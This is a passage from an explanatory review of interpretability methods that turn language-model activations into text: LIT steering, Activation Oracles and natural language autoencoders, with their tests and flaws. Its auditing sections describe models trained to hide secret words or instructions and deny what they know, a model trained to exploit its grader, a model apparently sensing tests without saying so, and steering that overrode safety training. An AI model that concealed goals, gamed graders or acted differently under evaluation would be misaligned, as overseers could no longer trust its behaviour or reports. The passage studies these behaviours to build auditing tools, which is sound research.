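The dataset also has problems. Nangia and colleagues built it for masked models, which fill in blanks, and scored only the words that the two sentences share, so that a sentence wouldn't score higher just because "John" is a more common name than "Shaniqua". They knew of no practical way to do this for models like Llama. Pan and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole sentences, so part of the gap probably reflects word frequency and would remain in an unbiased model. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that short, isolated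 sentences reveal little about biases that depend on context. The notes with the *CrowS-Pairs* code warn that the data may not be a good indicator of social bias, because Blodgett and colleagues found serious noise in it in 2021. The test shows that LIT can move a model's probabilities in a chosen direction, but not that the steered model would treat people more fairly.

### Tone and personas

In the sentiment test, the target model receives the opening of a web text with a positive or negative tone and has to continue it in the opposite tone. The test uses 2,500 openings of each kind and 25 continuations per opening. A classifier rates the continuations from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The comparison includes DExperts, a 2021 method that fine-tunes a positive and a negative copy of the model and uses them to adjust its output.

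| Method | Steering towards positive (higher is better) | Steering towards negative (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 2.80 | 2.69 |
| DExperts | 2.43 | 3.32 |
| RepE | **3.19** | 2.52 |
| LIT | 2.83 | **2.41** |

RepE was better at making the text positive, and LIT was better at making it negative. When steering toward positive text, LIT scored barely higher than a plain instruction and produced slightly fewer positive continuations (23.0% against 24.5%). But its text was more varied than RepE's in both directions. Pan and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores and no result for an unsteered model, so it's unclear how much any of the methods changed the tone.

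The researchers also steered Llama to express love for the Golden Gate Bridge, imitating Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 version of Anthropic's model that mentioned the bridge in nearly every reply. The model steered with LIT suggested the bridge's toll plaza when asked how to spend ten dollars, and a grilled cheese sandwich inspired by the bridge when asked for a recipe. Steering with RepE produced bridge puns that sometimes broke down into gibberish. LIT's training data did not include this persona, so the decoder can steer towards behaviour it wasn't trained on.

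This example is a much weaker comparison with RepE than the bias test is. Here RepE only added a fixed vector to the activations, without any training, while LIT changed the model's weights. The published examples cover three personas with three questions each, and there are no scores.

LIT's steering also had side effects. When Pan and colleagues steered Llama to promote veganism and asked what colour the sky is, it replied that the sky wasn't the point and scolded the user. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, measures the desired behaviour and performance on the original task separately, because a high score on the first doesn't show that steering succeeded. Pan's group measured how varied the steered text was, but not whether the steered models could still do other tasks. In another experiment, steering overrode the target model's safety training.

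### Is LIT better because bias isn't linear?

RepE made Llama's average gap larger. Pan and colleagues explain that it lowered the probability of the stereotyped sentence so far that the model came to favour the other one. They suspect this happened because a concept such as bias isn't linear, meaning that no single direction in activation space corresponds to it. RepE pushes activations along one direction, whereas the decoder can supply a different gradient for each activation.

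Other research makes this plausible. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes growing evidence that linear steering fails systematically, including theoretical work on concepts that no linear intervention can reach. But it also describes a different cause of failure, which is that models can store several features in overlapping directions, so a push along one disturbs the others. RepE could therefore have unwanted effects even if bias is linear.

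The researchers did not test their explanation, and the bias results don't fit it very well. SFT isn't restricted to a single direction either, yet on Llama it did worse than RepE on both measures. DPO uses the same dataset as SFT and came close to LIT, so the training objective seems to matter a lot. RepE may also have overshot simply because its steering was too strong, and the table gives its results at only one setting. The sentiment results fit the explanation somewhat better. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports that earlier studies found sentiment is often readable with a linear method. RepE did best at positive steering, though not at negative.

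On their project page, Pan and colleagues also say that RepE works less well for open-ended concepts because it is designed for concepts with two opposite sides. In the bridge example, its vector came from prompts about loving and hating the Golden Gate Bridge. Both prompts mention the bridge, so taking the difference between them probably removes part of what the researchers wanted to add. That would put RepE at a disadvantage even if every concept were linear.

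One could directly test whether nonlinearity explains LIT's lead by using the decoder's gradient to train one fixed vector instead of the LoRA weights. If that vector steered the model just as well, nonlinearity couldn't be the explanation.

### Does good steering mean accurate reading?

Pan and colleagues answer the worry about hallucination partly by arguing that the decoder must decode a concept fairly correctly to steer the model towards a different one. This argument has some merit, because a probe can find information in activations that has no effect on what the model does. Barez and colleagues also point out that a complex enough probe may construct a property that the activations don't meaningfully encode, which is a real concern for a decoder with billions of parameters. *Representation Without Control* therefore treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either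 alone.

LIT passes an important part of that test because the model's replies changed as intended. The decoder's gradient must therefore affect something the target model uses to produce its output. This was not guaranteed. Training only has to make the decoder's pirate answers more probable, and it could have found activations that did this without changing the model's speech.

This still doesn't show that the decoder interprets the model correctly. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that successful steering identifies a control handle, a change to the activations that reliably changes behaviour. They argue that it doesn't establish that the model itself uses the concept the researchers have in mind, because the change may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut. LIT's handle is especially hard to interpret because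 it consists of weight changes across 16 layers.

Steering is also easier for the decoder than reading. The goal is already fixed, so the decoder only needs to distinguish which small changes to the activations bring them closer to it. To answer an open question about unfamiliar activations, it has to find the right description among all the possible ones without adding false details. A decoder could therefore steer reliably and still fail at reading. For example, the decoder that placed Mohammad Aziz in Pakistan, when the target model had learned that he was French, might still work well for steering a model to talk like a pirate.

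Steering also doesn't rule out text inversion. If the decoder works by recovering the words of an instruction, its gradient would push the target's activations towards those that the word "pirate" normally produces, and a model with such activations would probably talk like a pirate. The procedure makes text inversion easy because the decoder generates its 15 answers from the activations of the instruction itself, where traces of the word are strongest.

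Research on another interpretability tool also suggests that a tool can be good for reading activations without being good for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, and found almost no relation between how interpretable they were and how well they steered (rank correlation −0.07, 95% confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07). Sparse autoencoders work very differently from LIT, so the result may not apply to it.

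Steering a fact would test the argument more directly. Researchers could use the decoder's gradient to change its answer about which country a person comes from, then ask the target model the same question. If the target named the new country and its other answers stayed the same, that would be much better evidence that the decoder had located the fact. No published steering test involves a fact of this kind.

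## Later methods that put activations into words

After LIT, researchers still trained decoders but changed what the decoders learned from. Activation Oracles, from December 2025, added other tasks to the LatentQA dataset. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic published in May 2026, train mostly on a calculated score instead of written answers.

### Activation Oracles

An Activation Oracle is a LatentQA decoder trained on about a million examples of three kinds. The first kind is questions about system prompts, taken from the LatentQA dataset. The second comes from seven existing classification datasets, reworded as yes/no questions such as whether a film review is positive. The third and largest kind, about 600,000 examples, needs no labels. The oracle receives activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens of a text and has to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after them.

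The activations come from three depths of the target model (25%, 50% and 75% of the way through), whereas LIT's training used one layer. They also enter the decoder differently. LIT overwrites the vectors at the dummy tokens, but the researchers behind *Activation Oracles* found that this made activations grow excessively during training. They add the new vector to the old one instead:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

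Here h is the oracle's vector at a dummy token after its second layer, v is the activation from the target model, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers, and differences between two activations, reach the oracle at the same scale.

The main tests are auditing games, in which researchers fine-tune a model to hide something and then check whether a tool can find it. In Taboo, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without stating it. In User Gender, a model adapts its answers to the user's gender but denies knowing it. In Secret Side Constraint, Llama-3.3-70B follows but never mentions an extra instruction written in base64, an encoding that people can't read at a glance.

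On Taboo, the oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method, which uses the model's internals. On Secret Side Constraint, the scores were 59% and 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best black-box method, which uses only the model's text, on two of the three games.

Taboo is the more convincing result, although the oracle still failed four times out of five. The secret word is in the model's weights, not the prompt, so text inversion can't recover it. Secret Side Constraint puts its hidden instruction in the prompt, so a decoder could also pass by recovering the coded string and decoding it.

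Decoders trained only on the LatentQA dataset already matched the best white-box methods to within the margin of error on all three games. But they were sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They scored 91% on User Gender with the best learning rate and 65% with the second best. Moving the insertion point from layer 0, which LIT uses, to layer 1 added 11 points on Secret Side Constraint. So some of the improvement over LIT comes from better settings rather than more data.

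The variety of the data seems to matter too. For Qwen3-8B, a mixture of 400,000 examples that included the token-prediction task beat one of the same size without it on most measures. Using all one million examples improved the results further.

### Complaints from users

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the released oracles on safety-related questions, mostly about Qwen3-32B as it reasoned through problems. A Claude model rated 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. More specific answers were often wrong. In one case, the target model was working out how to arrange plates in a circle, but the oracle's answer was about the letters in "BANANA". When the researchers asked the oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept giving 10 and 12, even when the true answer was 138 or −8,369.

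They also built a test that text inversion can't pass, because the same words appear in different contexts. They collected 54 short phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that the target wrote both when a problem was complete and when it lacked a necessary fact. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. This is a bad result for the oracle, but if the target hadn't detected the gap, its activations might contain no sign of it.

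The oracle did better at detecting that the researchers had steered the target towards talking like a pirate. It detected the steering at a strength where another model, given only the text, detected no change.

Another experiment used topics that Qwen censors, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them, apparently because fine-tuning had loosened its censorship and it was answering from its own knowledge. The ICML version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations.

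### Replacing the LatentQA dataset

In June 2026, Bauer and colleagues traced much of the vagueness to the LatentQA dataset. Its questions ask for details of a complicated prompt, and the activations often don't contain those details in an accessible form, which encourages guessing. The questions are also about the prompt rather than the target's own reasoning, and an outdated model wrote them.

Their replacement starts from reasoning that the target model wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cuts the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Nobody checks that the activations contain the answer, so the method reduces the problem of labels without ground truth but doesn't remove it.

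On the researchers' own benchmark, where 0 is chance, the new questions alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. The full recipe also takes activations from several adjacent layers, uses text the target model generated for the token-prediction task, and doubles the strength of the inserted activations. It scored 0.435. Bauer and colleagues call the capability gains marginal and the usability gains substantial.

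They also found that some poor results came from the scoring method. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, so their accuracy is near chance, but they still give "Yes" a higher probability when it is correct. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

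Bauer and colleagues use this to explain the near-chance result on sycophancy that Jakkli and colleagues reported. The explanation doesn't seem to fit, because that result, 0.60, was already an AUC. It came from only 20 prompts, so the difference could be due to the small sample or to the different test.

Repeated sampling offers some protection against invented answers. In Bauer and colleagues' set-up, single answers on Taboo were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only the cases where at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases qualified.

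In an early, less encouraging experiment, the researchers trained a model on the same tasks with the preceding text in place of the activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They don't consider this strong evidence because they ran the experiment only once. If the result holds up, oracles would add little to monitoring a model whose text is available, though they could still help compare two versions of a model.

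### Descriptions scored by reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, took a different approach to the lack of labels. Both parts of an NLA are based on copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z, and the reconstructor turns z back into a vector R(z). Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors:

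loss = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor can learn its task by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer trains by reinforcement learning because gradients don't pass through a choice of words. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

A good reconstruction doesn't require readable English, and some early runs without a warm start produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore start by training both parts on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they prompt to describe what a language model would be thinking about at that point in the text. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to the style of these summaries. So the method still uses written labels, which are guesses from text, as in LatentQA.

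The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. The score is 0.3–0.4 after the warm start and reaches 0.6–0.8 by the end of training.

A verbalizer describes whatever helps reconstruction, which may not be what a researcher wants to know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore fine-tuned verbalizers for Claude Opus 4.6 on the LatentQA dataset to answer questions. The fine-tuned verbalizers did better than a decoder with no earlier training on activations, but a model first trained to reproduce the preceding tokens often did just as well and took less compute to train. Rewording a question also shifted scores by about 10%, and the decoders still confidently made up answers.

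### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model replied in it, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. This is good evidence for the descriptions because the faulty data exists independently of them.

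In the audit, the researchers also looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged it if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. More realistic prompts generally lowered the rate.

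Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that these results don't show that the model believes it is being tested. An activation that only tracked whether a prompt looks artificial would respond to the same changes. The NLA evidence does show that something inside the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and that alone is useful to an auditor.

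In a separate auditing game, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that grades its answers. AI agents with an NLA could discover this without access to the training data. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so some of the knowledge may have come from the verbalizer's own weights. That matters less here than it did for the invented people, because those weights came from the model under investigation.

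### False claims that survive reconstruction

NLA descriptions contain many false statements, even about the text the target has just processed. Given a passage on Korean history, a verbalizer may name a historical source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims recurring at several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers had expected it to fall, because removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones.

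But reconstruction depends very little on most details. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed each of 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to a false alternative. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed much of the information known to be there. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, while masking its content words ruined the reconstruction, so reconstruction seems to depend mainly on the gist.

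*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) found a similar pattern. It used the reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. The activation's own description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat a version of itself with one false claim edited in only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points), which isn't clearly better than chance. The test treats the original description as true, so any false claims already in it would make the comparison less clear.

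Such claims are common. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' assertions. When the researchers trained three new NLAs, false claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, even though the descriptions became more useful for answering questions about the text. Anthropic's flat rate came from different models and a different judge, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

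Lek and colleagues also identify a flaw in the training score. NLAs scale every activation to length 1. For descriptions that leave several activations possible, with average μ, the lowest achievable loss is:

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the loss stays at 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and informative statement. An alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove it. This kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in false claims, though it still doesn't reward truth directly.

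Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reward accuracy for claims that another model can check against the text. A short final stage of training with this reward made those claims substantially more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The method also can't check claims about what the model being described is thinking, which are the ones an auditor most needs.

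The same study has the best evidence that NLAs can reveal something a model can't report. Qwen3-8B identified the historical period of a book, or the native language of an essay's author, more accurately from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. This held for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so someone with access to a stronger model might not need the NLA for these tasks.

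NLAs seem to be less useful for predicting behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an AI agent read a transcript and estimated whether a given change to the prompt would alter the target's behaviour. It could also consult an Activation Oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. Bazzani and Mossing report that several such tools, including NLAs, gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone.

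NLAs can also describe differences between two models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of its Taboo versions and recovered most of the secret words. On models fine-tuned to give harmful advice, the best specialised methods did better than NLAs.

### Related decoders

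Several other projects train models to explain internal states. In 2025, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, built a decoder that describes what a model has inferred about its user. Their Predictive Concept Decoders, from the same year, first pass an activation through a small set of learned concepts, so each answer has to depend on those concepts.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, by Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues, trains models on the results of experiments, such as what happens when researchers patch an activation. These answers come from measurements of the model, unlike most LatentQA labels. *Activation Oracles* cites the study's finding that models explain their own computations better than a different model can.

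### Sentences and mechanisms

The four main methods differ in what they learn from and in how far a user can check their output:

| Method | Training signal | Output | Available check on truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | None | Continuation of a chosen prompt | Questions with known answers |
| LIT | AI-written answers about prompts | Answers to questions | Known answers; steering, which tests control more than truth |
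| Activation Oracles | The same answers, classification labels and nearby tokens | Answers to questions | Models with planted secrets; agreement between samples |
| NLAs | AI-written summaries, then reconstruction error | Unprompted descriptions | Reconstruction, which is weak for single claims; recurrence across tokens |

All four methods produce sentences without showing the steps between the activation and the words. Barez and colleagues therefore group LatentQA with Patchscopes and the logit lens, separately from sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis. A sparse autoencoder also learns by reconstruction, but it rebuilds an activation from a few active features, which a researcher can inspect one at a time. People or models still have to name the features, and the names can be wrong.

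Circuit analysis traces how such features affect one another. Šekrst and Geld describe an example in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin", and when researchers replaced it with a "California" feature, the answer changed to "Sacramento". Replacing a feature tests a particular step in the computation, but circuit analysis takes a lot of work for each prompt and relies on a simplified stand-in for the model that may not match the original.

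In the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic used both NLA descriptions and circuit analysis to study one problem. The researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Using circuit analysis, the researchers then found features for a number ending in 91 that were active as the model read the question. These features influenced the final answer more strongly than the tool's result.
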